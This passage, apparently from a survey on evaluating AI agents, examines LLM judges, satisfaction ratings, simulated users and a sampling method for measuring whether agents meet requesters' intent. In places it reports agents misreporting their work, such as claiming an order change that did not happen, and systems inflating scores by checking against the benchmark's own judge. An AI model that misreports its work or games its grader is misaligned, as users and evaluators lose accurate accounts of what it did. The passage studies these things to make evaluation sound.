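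Such results may not hold for other kinds of task. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares six judging methods on 931 human-labelled runs by phone agents. A judge trained on web runs was less accurate on these runs than any of the six. The paper also reports that misjudging 10–15% of runs can change agent rankings substantially, and WebJudge's error rate with o4-mini was in that range.

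### How ambiguity disappears from agreement figures

The 97.0% agreement is for clear requests, because Xue and colleagues removed or reworded tasks with several possible interpretations when they built Online-Mind2Web. This is sensible for testing how well agents navigate websites, but agreement on those tasks is weak evidence of agreement on requests that people would interpret in different ways.

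Other validation studies keep such requests but give people and the judge the same criteria. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts received the judge's instructions, completion criteria and data, so that the comparison would measure "agreement on the same judging task". In *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark of personalised web agents, three of the paper's authors labelled sampled cases using the judge's rubric. The judge matched their labels on 97% of cases for task success and 88% for the user's preferences. As with *AmbiBench* and *EverydayBench*, this agreement shows that the judge applies the criteria as people do, but it does not show whether the criteria are right.

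Chong and colleagues instead let people label a subgoal as a success, a failure or ambiguous, and counted every ambiguous case as agreement with the judge. For an agent built on GPT-5, they report a kappa of 0.84 on 42 subgoals from airline tasks and 0.92 on 31 subgoals from a second benchmark, ToolSandbox. They don't report how many subgoals people labeled ambiguous.

Whether ambiguous subgoals are counted can greatly change a judge's measured agreement with people. Suppose a judge grades 40 subgoals and passes 24. A person finds 30 of the 40 clear, agrees with the judge on 26 of those, and calls the other ten ambiguous. The requester later settles those ten and agrees with the judge on five. Agreement is 87% on the clear subgoals alone (26 of 30) and 78% on all of them (31 of 40).

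| Treatment of the ten ambiguous subgoals | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as agreement | 36 of 40 | 0.79 |
| Leave them out | 26 of 30 | 0.72 |
| Use the requester's verdicts | 31 of 40 | 0.54 |

(The kappas assume that the judge's errors are evenly split between wrong passes and wrong failures on the clear subgoals, and that the requester confirms half of its passes and half of its failures on the others.)

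Under the first rule, the judge could reverse all ten of its verdicts on the ambiguous subgoals without changing the agreement rate. Reporting the second row and the number of ambiguous cases would be more honest, and would show the benchmark's builders which requests to check with a requester.

Across the four agent models that Chong and colleagues checked, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. The two lowest values, 0.60 and 0.71, came from the agent built on GPT-4.1, which was also the judge's model. A model may be worse at noticing its own mistakes, but with about 40 subgoals in each sample, the low values could also be due to chance. Small samples are common in such checks. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that its authors agreed with their judge on 43 of 50 final verdicts, which is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 74% to 93%.

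### The case for replacing assessors

Retrieval researchers have debated LLM judges for longer than agent researchers have, and the advantages they cite also apply to agents. A model can label documents almost instantly, without the recruitment and training that human assessors need. This saves considerable time and work on a TREC collection with tens of thousands of judgments. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that researchers can therefore judge larger collections and repeat evaluations more often.

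A model also applies much the same standard over time, apart from the small run-to-run changes that Ayyagari measured. When Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge three times with GPT-4o, the agents' success rates had an average standard deviation of only 1.1 points.

A language model can agree with people about as closely as people agree with each other. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.46 between Gemini 1.5 Pro and the original assessors on the 2019 Deep Learning queries, with judgments reduced to relevant or not relevant. The academics who re-judged that collection for Parry and colleagues had a kappa of only about 0.3 with the same assessors. The comparison is loose and probably favors Gemini, because the academics saw fewer of the obviously irrelevant passages. Still, it would be unfair to require a model to agree with an assessor more closely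 than another person does.

The strongest evidence for LLM judges comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which has used them alongside trained assessors since late 2022. According to Balog and colleagues, Microsoft's researchers chose the judge's instructions by how well its verdicts matched feedback from real searchers, and found that it could do substantially better than third-party human judges. Unlike the agent studies above, this work tested the judge against people who had the need themselves.

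### The UMBRELA dispute

By 2023, researchers had used GPT-3.5 to re-judge a TREC collection and obtained a rank correlation (τ) of 0.86 with the human ranking, but they warned against replacing human judges. In 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues used UMBRELA, an open-source LLM judge, on 75 ranked lists submitted to a TREC track and obtained a τ of 0.89. They concluded that its judgments "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring how well systems perform.

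Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the data. They removed the 15 weakest systems, because very poor systems are easy to tell apart from good ones, and τ fell to 0.84. Among the top 20 systems, τ was 0.51, which means the model and the human assessors ordered nearly one pair in four differently. The system that UMBRELA ranked first was fifth by human judgment.

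This is a good reason not to use UMBRELA to pick the best system, but it doesn't show that people would do much better. Any two sets of judgments will disagree more about systems with similar scores, and Clarke and Dietz don't compare the top 20 under two sets of human judgments. People had also judged only 27 queries, so some of the disagreement may be noise in the human ranking. Over whole leaderboards, UMBRELA's 0.89 is about what Parry and colleagues got by replacing human assessors with other humans.

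The scores depend on the choice of model, just as they depend on the choice of human assessor. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) collected 42 sets of LLM judgments for the same 25 queries. Many of the sets produced similar rankings of the systems but differed in how high the scores were.

### Systems that use their own judge

Clarke and Dietz's second objection is that a model that judges documents can also rank them, so a system's builders can put the judge inside the system. This objection has no equivalent for human judges. Clarke's team deliberately built such a system by collecting results from 15 preliminary rankings, having GPT-4o judge them in much the way UMBRELA would, and submitting the documents in the resulting order. The submission placed fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human judgment.

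Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team added UMBRELA as a final step. This improved the search results according to human judgments, so teams would have a legitimate reason to do it. But UMBRELA could no longer measure the systems properly. The τ between its ranking and the human ranking fell to 0.63 for the top 60 systems and was −0.40 for the top five, where the two rankings put seven of the ten pairs in opposite orders. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA but between 0.68 and 0.72 under human judgment.

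An agent's developers could do the same by having the agent check its work with the benchmark's judge and retry until the work passes. Suppose the agent succeeds on half of its attempts and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. Without the check, the agent's true success rate and its score are both 50%. With unlimited independent retries, its score rises to 100%, while its true success rate rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. The agent has improved, but its score now overstates its success rate by 20 points, and a better agent that uses the same check would get the same score.

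Balog and colleagues tested whether a language model judge favors systems that use any language model, even one different from the judge. They built a "perfect" ranking of search results from the human assessors' labels, along with deliberately damaged versions, and scored these alongside real systems. The table shows nDCG@10 on the 2019 Deep Learning queries.

| Ranking | Human judgments | Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments |
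|---|---|---|
| Perfect by the human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| The same, with the first and last results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as ranker | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| RankT5, a smaller language-model ranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| BM25 word matching | 0.506 | 0.712 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored both language-model rankers above the "perfect" ranking, which was derived from human assessors' labels. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias. A complete reversal is hard to dismiss, but some of it may be ordinary disagreement between assessors, since a second group of people would also score the "perfect" ranking below perfect. Scoring the same rankings with a second set of human labels would show how much of the reversal is specific to language models.

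The bias is more likely to come from language models assessing relevance in similar ways than from the style of the text. Style didn't seem to be the cause, because the judge's grades didn't rise when Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the documents.

### One reading for every task

Shared assumptions are a particular problem when requests are ambiguous. TREC assigns different topics to different assessors, so one person's unusual interpretations affect only a few topics. An LLM judge applies the same habits of interpretation to every task. If it always takes "last year" to mean the calendar year, an agent will fail whenever it chooses the financial year, and adding tasks won't correct the bias. Dietz and colleagues call this a loss of variety of opinion. They recommend combining several models and leaving out any that is related to the system being judged, but warn that models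 with overlapping training data may still share biases. Jha found a mild example in three judges, which all leaned toward crowdworkers' verdicts.

Adding a human reviewer may not restore the variety. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to adopt it, even when it was clearly wrong. They suggest inserting deliberately wrong verdicts to check that reviewers are paying attention. Having reviewers decide before they see the judge's verdict would also help.

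A judge can learn one person's interpretation if it has enough examples. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate small model for each search topic on 64 to 256 documents that a single assessor had judged. These models' agreement with the human labels was between 0.81 and 0.88 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Prompted LLMs reached 0.32 to 0.58, and adding eight of the assessor's judgments to their instructions didn't consistently help.

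Few agent tasks will have 64 judged outcomes, but a written statement from the requester gives the same information with less effort. In Keller and colleagues' experiment, a model agreed with human assessors much more when people had written out the need than when a model had guessed it from the query. For the travel spending request, the requester would only need to write one sentence saying which twelve months they meant, and the judge could then grade the table against it.

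## User satisfaction ratings as the standard of comparison

A benchmark could ask requesters afterwards how satisfied they are, instead of having a judge guess what they meant. Star ratings are quick to give, and companies already collect them. If ratings measured intent satisfaction, builders could check any success score against them, and the person who wrote an ambiguous request would decide what it meant.

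### Searchers who make up for a worse system

Retrieval researchers have long asked whether systems that score better on a test collection also serve people better. Hersh and colleagues (*Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, 2000) picked the word-weighting method that most improved a search engine's test-collection score. They then asked people to find as many different answers to a question as they could, with and without that method, and people did not do significantly better with it. Turpin and Scholer (*User Performance versus Precision Measures for Simple Search Tasks*, 2006) gave searchers result lists with a mean average precision between 55% and 95%. This score had no significant relationship with how long people took to find one relevant document, and only a weak one with how many relevant documents they found in five minutes.

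Two other studies found a closer match. *How Well Does Result Relevance Predict Session Satisfaction?* (Huffman and Hochster, 2007) reported a strong relationship between the relevance of search results and people's satisfaction with the whole session. *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?* (Sanderson et al., 2010) had a large group of crowdworkers compare rankings from different systems. They tended to prefer the system with the better test-collection score, and nDCG matched their preferences best.

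The studies conflict largely because the first two measured what people achieved and the other two measured what people thought of the results. Someone with a poor list can skim past the bad documents or try another query. Smith and Kantor (2008), in *User Adaptation*, gave some of their 36 searchers deliberately degraded systems. Those searchers were as successful as the others but changed how they searched. People who only compare two lists have no chance to compensate. Small experiments can also miss a modest benefit, so Hersh and colleagues' result doesn't rule out that the better system helped.

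Users can also compensate for a weak agent. A programmer who corrects a coding agent for an hour may end up with working code, and a low rating may then be the only sign that the agent performed poorly. But an agent's user often sees only the agent's own account of what it did, whereas searchers can read the documents they are judging.

### Pleasant conversations and failed tasks

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) examines a common way to choose between customer-service agents. A language model plays customers in conversations with each agent, an LLM judge scores the conversations, and the company adopts the higher-scoring agent. Developers often validate such judges against human satisfaction ratings, so the study also tests whether those ratings track success.

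The conversations came from τ²-bench, in which agents serve the customers of an online shop or an airline. The agents can look up and change database records, and must follow the company's written policy. The benchmark's success check, called the verifiable reward, mainly compares the final database with the required one. The main experiment covered about 3,700 conversations with 25 agents, built from models by six providers.

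Three lay raters scored satisfaction from 1 to 7 in a separate sample of 150 conversations, without knowing which agent was involved or whether it had succeeded. Their scores agreed well. They gave 40 conversations a score of 5 or above, which counted as satisfied, and the agent had failed the task in 23 of those (57.5%). It had failed in 86 of all 150 (57.3%), so a good rating did not predict success. Ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return did not predict it any better.

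Users were satisfied in only 40 conversations, so the true failure rate among those could be anywhere from about 42% to 71%. The correlation between rating and success across all 150 conversations, −0.147, is firmer evidence and makes a useful positive relationship unlikely in this sample.

In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, v-neck, polyester shirt. The agent reported that it had made both changes, and the raters gave it 5.5 out of 7, but one of the orders had not changed. A customer who later received the wrong shirt would presumably have lowered that rating.

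The 150 conversations came from 12 configurations of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than from the 25 agents. The researchers had deliberately impaired four of these configurations. The raters noticed some of the damage, since three of the four had the lowest average ratings. The fourth cut every conversation off after six steps and never completed a task, but its conversations were helpful up to that point, and its average rating of 4.64 was the second highest.

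### Whose satisfaction and whose success

A language model played the customers from written instructions, and separate raters scored the agents. The raters read only the visible conversation and couldn't check the orders. Bodhwani and colleagues told them to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned them that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. This wording was reasonable because the study was meant to separate experience from success, but the ratings can't show how customers would rate an agent once they knew what it had done.

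The reward, too, reflects more than what the customer wanted. If someone demands a refund that the airline's policy forbids, an agent that refuses can earn a reward of 1 while one that gives in earns 0, even though the customer would rate the second agent higher.

This alone could hide a perfect relationship between ratings and whether customers got what they wanted. Suppose 50 customers ask for something the policy allows and 50 ask for something it forbids, and the agent handles half of each group correctly.

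| | Customer gets what they asked for | Customer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy allows the request | 25 (reward 1) | 25 (reward 0) |
| Policy forbids the request | 25 (reward 0) | 25 (reward 1) |

If customers are satisfied exactly when they get their way, half of the satisfied customers' conversations count as failures, and so do half of the dissatisfied customers' conversations. The ratings then match the customers' wishes exactly but are unrelated to the reward.

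Bodhwani and colleagues don't report how many of the failures with satisfied customers were of this kind. The T-shirt order was a different kind, because the agent failed to do something it was allowed to do. An evaluator would need to record both whether the customer got what they wanted and whether the agent followed the policy to tell the two kinds apart.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, came closer to asking the customer. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and then complete a survey about the agent. Participants reported whether the task had succeeded, with separate answers for an ordinary failure and for a request that policy ruled out. Zhou and colleagues still describe the benchmark's reward as "largely orthogonal" (nearly unrelated) to the quality that people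 perceived.

These raters had taken part in the conversations, so the weak relationship isn't just a result of asking bystanders. But they were following somebody else's instructions, and a wrong booking would not have affected them. Good work can also fail to earn the reward. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) explains that τ-bench accepts only one final database state and checks for required information by matching strings of text.

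### Averages over many conversations

Satisfaction ratings can help rank agents even when they are uninformative about single conversations. In the main experiment by Bodhwani and colleagues, a language model played an ordinary shopper and rated how each conversation felt, without seeing the task or the agent's actions. Its ratings were no better than chance at telling individual successes from failures. Yet the average ratings put the 25 agents in much the same order as the reward did, with a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) of about 0.84. Agents built on weak models failed more often and left the simulated shopper less satisfied.

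The LLM judge did better, with a ρ of 0.94. It was given the task and the agent's actions, and was instructed to prioritize following policy and solving the problem over politeness. Across the 25 agents, 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. Its advantage was smaller on the harder sample that the people rated, where 30 of the 63 conversations it accepted (47.6%) had failed, compared with 57.3% overall.

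The judge's ranking was least reliable for agents with similar rewards. When two agents' rewards differed by at least 0.1, the judge ranked the one with the lower reward higher less than 1% of the time. For the 87 pairs with a smaller difference, it did so 31% of the time. The simulated shopper was wrong on 30% of these close pairs, so having access to the task and the actions gave the judge no advantage. Averaging four judges didn't help either, because they tended to get the same pairs wrong.

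However, the agent with the lower reward is not always the worse one, because most agents' rewards had a standard error of 0.03 or 0.04. If the agents' errors are independent and the differences are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, ranking by reward puts about one in five close pairs in the wrong order. The 31% therefore measures how often two imperfect rankings disagree. A company choosing between such agents needs more tasks as well as a better judge.

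As judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also both favored the three agents built on GPT models, ranking them at the top although the reward ranked them third, seventh and ninth. Relative to GPT-5.5's ratings, Opus's were 0.75 points higher for Claude agents than for the others on the seven-point scale.

Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *PIPA* that outsiders' preferences can reflect success when agents differ enough. They showed 16 graduate-level participants pairs of conversations from τ-bench and asked which was more satisfactory. When two agents had the same success rate of 26%, participants tended to prefer the one with the better average score for how it worked, which covered things like following the user's request and using tools efficiently. They also tended to prefer the more successful of two agents that had the same overall average but success rates of 15% and 36%.

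Both results were statistically significant, but the test treated all the answers as independent even though each participant gave several. Because the study compared only two pairs of agents, other differences between the agents could also explain the preferences. The study still supports the modest view that people care about both the outcome and how an agent reaches it. A low score on a single satisfaction rating doesn't show which of the two the user was dissatisfied with.

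### Ratings from developers with real work

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from the people who made the requests. They were using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their own work. Each time the agent finished acting on an instruction, they saw a prompt in the chat window to rate it from one to five stars. The study, called PULSE, covered 15,000 users and more than 36,000 sessions. Users rated about 5% of interactions, which gave 1,747 rated sessions with an average of 4.07 stars.

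Chen and colleagues randomly assigned conversations to different versions of the agent. Users rated the version with Claude Sonnet 4 higher than those with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (by 5.9%) and GPT-5 (by 7.8%). Changes to the rest of the agent had smaller effects. For example, showing users the agent's plan raised ratings by 3.1%. These estimates use a statistical method that fills in missing ratings with predictions.

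Chen and colleagues also sorted the sessions into seven types of task and compared the ratings for each type with a related benchmark. In this table, a positive number means GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.

| Type of task | Difference in users' ratings | Difference in benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Fixing automated build and test runs | +24.1% | +28.9% |
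| Fixing issues in existing code | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Fixing underspecified issues | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Deep research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

GPT-5 did better on six of the seven benchmarks but got lower user ratings on four of the seven types of task. It did worse on administrative tasks by both measures, so the ratings and benchmarks disagreed on only three types. One of the three was underspecified issues, where users could tell the agent what they had meant. This result fits the idea that the benchmark misses part of what users wanted, but the difference in ratings was small.

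Some comparisons included as few as 35 ratings. The prediction errors in the paper suggest that the ratings have a standard deviation of around 1.2 stars. With 35 ratings for each model, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 stars, or roughly 7% of an average rating. Three of GPT-5's four losses are about that size or smaller, and only the loss on writing code from scratch is larger. Chen and colleagues describe a weak negative correlation between the two columns, but the figures in the table give a weak positive one, about 0.3, and seven points are too few to establish either.

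The benchmarks also used different tasks from the ones users requested. A model may do better on a benchmark's self-contained programs and worse on the half-described websites that users ask for, even if both measures are accurate. Testing whether the grader or the choice of tasks causes the disagreement would require running the benchmark's grader on the users' tasks, or asking users to judge the models' work on the benchmark's tasks.

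People who rate sessions may also differ from people who don't. The clearest difference Chen and colleagues found was that rated sessions contained more user messages. They found only small differences in how often the agent failed and in the tone of users' messages, but they couldn't observe whether satisfied people were more likely to leave a rating.

Suppose two agents each satisfy 70% of their users. Satisfied users of the first agent rate it 6% of the time and dissatisfied users 3%, so favourable ratings come from 4.2% of all its users and unfavourable ratings from 0.9%. About 82% of its ratings are therefore favourable. If both groups rate the second agent 6% of the time, 70% of its ratings are favourable. The first agent appears 12 points better although both satisfy the same share of users, and collecting more ratings at the same rates wouldn't correct this.

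Random assignment doesn't prevent this problem, because people decide whether to rate after they have used the agent. GPT-5's rated sessions had 32% fewer user messages and 16% fewer code pushes (uploads of finished changes to a shared copy of the project) than Claude Sonnet 4's. Chen and colleagues suggest that users gave up on GPT-5 earlier. If some did so without rating it, true satisfaction with GPT-5 could be even lower than measured.

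A developer's rating is better evidence of intent than a bystander's, but the developer gives it just after the agent announces that the work is finished, and may not have run the code. Ratings correlated at only about 0.1 with whether the session included saving or pushing the changes. By contrast, the maintainers who rejected about half of the test-passing patches had reviewed the code first.

### Asking again after the user has checked

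*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings both before and after a check, though from simulated users. It has 74 tasks that agents carry out in a web browser. For each task, a language model plays four people, such as a retiree with little technical knowledge or a manager with a deadline. In each role, the model rewrites the request in that person's words, answers the agent's questions, and rates its satisfaction with the delivered work from 1 to 5. For tasks that change something on a website, the model is then told what actually changed and rates the work again.

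Nine models attempted every task. On the website tasks, 800 runs failed the benchmark's check when a simulated user made the request. The simulated user rated these failed runs 3.55 on average at delivery and 2.39 after seeing the result. The share of these runs that the user believed had completed the task fell from 56% to 27%.

The second rating was also better at distinguishing success from failure. If one successful and one failed run are picked at random, the successful one gets the higher rating 62% of the time at delivery and 76% after the check, counting ties as half. But the rating fell in some runs where the agent had done what the user asked, so checking does not turn a satisfaction rating into a measure of intent satisfaction.

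In one task, a simulated retiree wanted to hire a freelancer and asked to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent any offer. The agent prepared the offer and stopped. The benchmark's check required a sent offer, so the run failed, but the user rated it 5 out of 5 at delivery. Li and colleagues looked for stops like this among the 343 website runs that scored below the same model's run on the original request.

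| Reason for the lower score | Runs | Rating at delivery | Rating after the check | Believed done at delivery | Believed done after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped as the user had asked | 138 | 3.69 | 1.86 | 62% | 7% |
| Other failure, misleading final report | 75 | 3.47 | 2.63 | 55% | 33% |
| Other failure, accurate final report | 130 | 3.13 | 2.31 | 41% | 24% |

Ratings fell most when the agent had stopped correctly. These stops make up 40% of the runs in the table but account for about 60% of the total fall in ratings. The language model playing the user still had the original instruction to send the offer, so after the check it graded the agent against that instruction. A real retiree who had asked to see the price first would probably not be disappointed to learn that nothing had been sent.

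Li and colleagues therefore use the rating at delivery to measure whether the agent served the user, and the later rating to check the result against the original goal. Neither rating quite measures intent satisfaction. At delivery, a misleading report can deceive the user, and failures that were reported misleadingly did get higher ratings than those reported honestly. After the check, the simulated user knows the facts but applies the benchmark's goal. It would be better to get the second rating by showing the user what had changed, along with their own messages, and asking whether this was what they had wanted.

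Satisfaction can also be low when the benchmark records a complete success. Of 646 runs that met every requirement for a simulated person, only 62.7% got the top rating, compared with 84.1% of complete successes on the original requests. Some of the lower ratings may reflect wishes that the benchmark doesn't check, such as a shorter answer or a cheaper option. Others may only reflect how the model simulates a demanding customer.

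### Generous simulated users

Two human annotators rated a sample of the same work on the same scale. At delivery, each matched the simulated user's rating exactly in about 37% of cases and came within one point in nearly 80%. After the check, exact agreement was between 32% and 36%. Results may therefore change when a person replaces the simulated user. The annotators were outsiders too, so these figures don't show whose ratings were closer to a real requester's.

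Several experiments suggest that simulated users rate agents too highly. In the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall quality higher than people did by 18% of the scale, and how human it seemed by 55%. For the 16 simulators in the paper's main results, the average error across the survey's questions was between 22% and 38% of the scale. Claude 3 Haiku had the smallest error despite being one of the oldest and weakest models, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily give more realistic ratings.

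*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) compared human and simulated users who asked an assistant to help plan trips, meals, gifts and how to learn new skills. Both groups rated the assistant's answers from 0 to 2. Other people also rated the simulated users' conversations, which helps show whether higher ratings reflect better conversations or more generous raters.

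| Quality of the answers | Simulated users, own conversations | Human annotators, same conversations | Human users, own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 1.997 | 1.873 | 1.651 |
| Practical usefulness | 1.997 | 1.820 | 1.573 |
| Variety of options | 1.908 | 1.614 | 1.661 |

Simulated users rated detail 0.346 higher on average than human users did. The gap was only 0.124 when people and simulated users rated the same conversations, and the figures for practical usefulness are similar. The rest of the gap could have several causes. The human users talked to a wider range of assistants and asked more specific questions that exposed more false statements. They were also rating plans made for them, which may have made them more critical than annotators reading somebody else's. For variety, the whole difference arises because simulated users give the same conversations higher ratings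 than people do.

In Wang and colleagues' data, simulated users gave the top score for detail in 99.7% of conversations, while human users gave it in 68.3%. Even if simulated users were equally generous to every agent, ratings this close to the maximum would not distinguish a good assistant from an excellent one.

A simulator can also distort ratings by changing the conversation being rated. Kim and colleagues read 50 airline conversations and found that the simulated customer departed from its instructions in 11, for example by contradicting them or leaving out details. Agents then get credit or blame for handling a request other than the one in the instructions. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the same agent's success rate on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

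People also played the customer in 18 of those tasks. On the tasks where the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants in the United States. On those where it had succeeded in three of five runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time. Part of the change is chance, because an agent with a 30% chance of success on a task will fail five times in a row about one time in six, so tasks chosen for their extreme results tend to look less extreme when repeated. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, though it rests on only three tasks.

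Language models sometimes give lower ratings than people do. When Chen and colleagues had three models read the coding sessions as outside judges and predict the developers' star ratings, the predictions were too low. One of the models, o3, rarely gave five stars. Predicted and actual ratings had correlations of only 0.14 to 0.23. Because even the direction of the error depends on the setting and the role the model plays, subtracting a fixed amount from every model-generated rating won't make it match what people would give.

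## Measuring the gap between the score and the intent

To measure the gap, evaluators need requesters to judge only a sample of each agent's runs. A few hundred verdicts per agent are enough to estimate how often it does what requesters intended to within about five percentage points, provided that the evaluators pick the runs at random and ask requesters what they want before the agent starts.

### Deciding whose intent counts

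The evaluators first choose whose verdict decides whether a run succeeded. For a bug fix, that could be the user who reported the bug or the project's maintainer. For a refund, it could be the customer or the airline. Either choice can be right. If both verdicts matter, the evaluators can collect both and report a separate success rate for each, because an average would not represent either party's judgment.

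Benchmark builders who invented their requests can add some from people who need the work done, or use experts in place of those people and say so when they publish the results.

Each requester then writes a few lines about their intent before any agent starts, covering the outcome they want, what would be just as good, and what would make the work useless. For the table of travel spending, the requester might specify the financial year, flights and hotels only, any spreadsheet format, and no changes to the original records. If agents can ask questions, the requester answers them from this note.

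Users have to write the note before they see the agent's output because people adapt to what they see. Someone who meant a different period may see a neat table for the calendar year and decide that it will do. They should be free to accept it, but without the note nobody would know that the agent had misread them. Notes from many people who made the same request also show how common each reading is, which is needed to calculate an expected score.

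### Sampling passes and failures

For each agent, the evaluators draw one random sample from the runs the grader passed and another from the runs it failed. An audit of passes alone, like TestJack's, can only lower a score because it can't find runs that the grader wrongly failed.

Suppose agents A and B each complete 2,000 runs, and requesters check 300 runs from each.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
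| Runs the grader passed | 1,400 (70%) | 1,320 (66%) |
| Sampled passes that requesters accepted | 140 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Sampled failures that requesters accepted | 10 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Estimated intent satisfaction | 52% | 57.9% |
| 95% interval | 47–57% | 53–62% |
| Gap | +18 points | +8 points |

Each of A's sampled passes stands for seven runs (1,400/200) and each sampled failure for six (600/100). Requesters would therefore accept about 140 × 7 + 10 × 6 = 1,040 of the 2,000 runs, or 52%. If q is the success score, a the share of sampled passes that requesters accept and b the share of sampled failures they accept, the general formula is

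p = q·a + (1 − q)·b

The standard error is approximately

√[q²·a(1 − a)/200 + (1 − q)²·b(1 − b)/100]

which is 2.4 points for A. It rises to 2.5 after allowing for the fact that the 2,000 runs are themselves only a sample of what the agent might do, so the 95% interval extends about five points either way.

A led by 4 points on the success score, with a standard error of 1.5, which would be statistically significant if the runs were independent. B now leads by 5.9 points on intent satisfaction, with a standard error of 3.4 and a 95% interval from −0.8 to 12.6. The benchmark result is no longer good evidence for A, and B is probably the better agent, but the interval includes zero. If the true difference is 5.9 points, the evaluators would need about three times as many labels for an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero.

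They should fix that number in advance, because an ordinary 95% interval is valid only if they check it once. Adding labels a few at a time and stopping when B's lead becomes significant means checking it repeatedly. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 audits and checked the interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The ordinary interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a kind of interval that allows for repeated checks, did so in 99.5% but was wider on average.

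The split between passes and failures matters less. The most efficient allocation labels each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the evaluators' verdicts within it. For A, this gives 234 passes and 66 failures, which would lower the variance by only about 5%. Drawing runs without regard to the grader's verdicts would lose more precision, since the evaluators would need about 390 labels instead of 300 to match the two separate samples.

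Missing answers can distort the estimate more than a poor split. If 20 of the 200 requesters in A's sample of passes never replied, their verdicts could move the estimate by up to seven points. Evaluators can show this by calculating the result twice, counting all the missing verdicts first as acceptances and then as rejections.

### Letting the requester check the result

The requester should see more than the agent's closing message. They need the work itself and a plain account of what changed, such as the current order in the shop's database. Bodhwani and colleagues concluded that a judge's reliability depends on its access to evidence, not on how capable the model is, and there is little reason to think human judges differ. The evaluators hide which agent did the work and what the grader decided, then ask the requester whether the result is what they wanted. A yes or no with a one-sentence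 explanation is enough.

Requesters notice some faults only after they use the result, as with the default font. For requests like that, the evaluators can ask some of the requesters again a week later and report how many changed their minds.

### Separating ambiguity from error

Requesters rejected 60 of A's 200 sampled passes. Each rejection could mean that the grader overlooked bad work or that the agent did a reasonable job of the wrong thing. A secondary assessor can help distinguish these cases by judging each of the 60 twice. The assessor first reads only the request and decides whether the work is reasonable on any sensible reading of it, then reads the requester's note and judges again.

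Suppose the results are as follows. Each rejected pass stands for seven runs in 2,000, or 0.35 points of the success score.

| Secondary assessor's verdicts | Rejected passes | Likely cause | Share of A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable on any reading | 20 | Grader error | 7.0 points |
| Reasonable, but not what the note describes | 30 | Ambiguous request | 10.5 points |
| Acceptable even after reading the note | 10 | The two people disagree | 3.5 points |

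These add up to 21 points of undeserved credit. The grader also failed some good work, which offsets three of those points and leaves the 18-point gap.

The three causes need different remedies. A better check would fix the first. For the second, the builders could clarify the request, let agents ask about it or accept more than one outcome. The ten cases in the last group may include careless verdicts, differences in strictness and wishes the requester forgot to write down, so the evaluators should take all ten back to the requester.

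They should also keep every individual verdict and record who gave it, when, and what that person had seen. If they store only the majority vote, they can't tell whether one assessor rejected nearly everything or whether all the rejections came from one department. The methods described below for resampling and modelling assessors also need the individual verdicts.

### Correcting a score with known error rates

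The labels also let us calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each agent. Out of every 100 runs by A, requesters would accept 52, and the grader passed 49 of those, so its sensitivity is 49/52 = 0.94. They would reject the other 48, and the grader failed 27 of those, so its specificity is 27/48 = 0.56. For B, sensitivity is 0.91 and specificity is 0.69.

Solving the misclassification formula for the true rate gives

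p = (q + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models used as judges, with an interval that accounts for uncertainty in s and c. For A, the correction necessarily gives 52% because s and c come from the same labels. It saves work only when evaluators measure s and c once and then correct scores on unlabelled runs.

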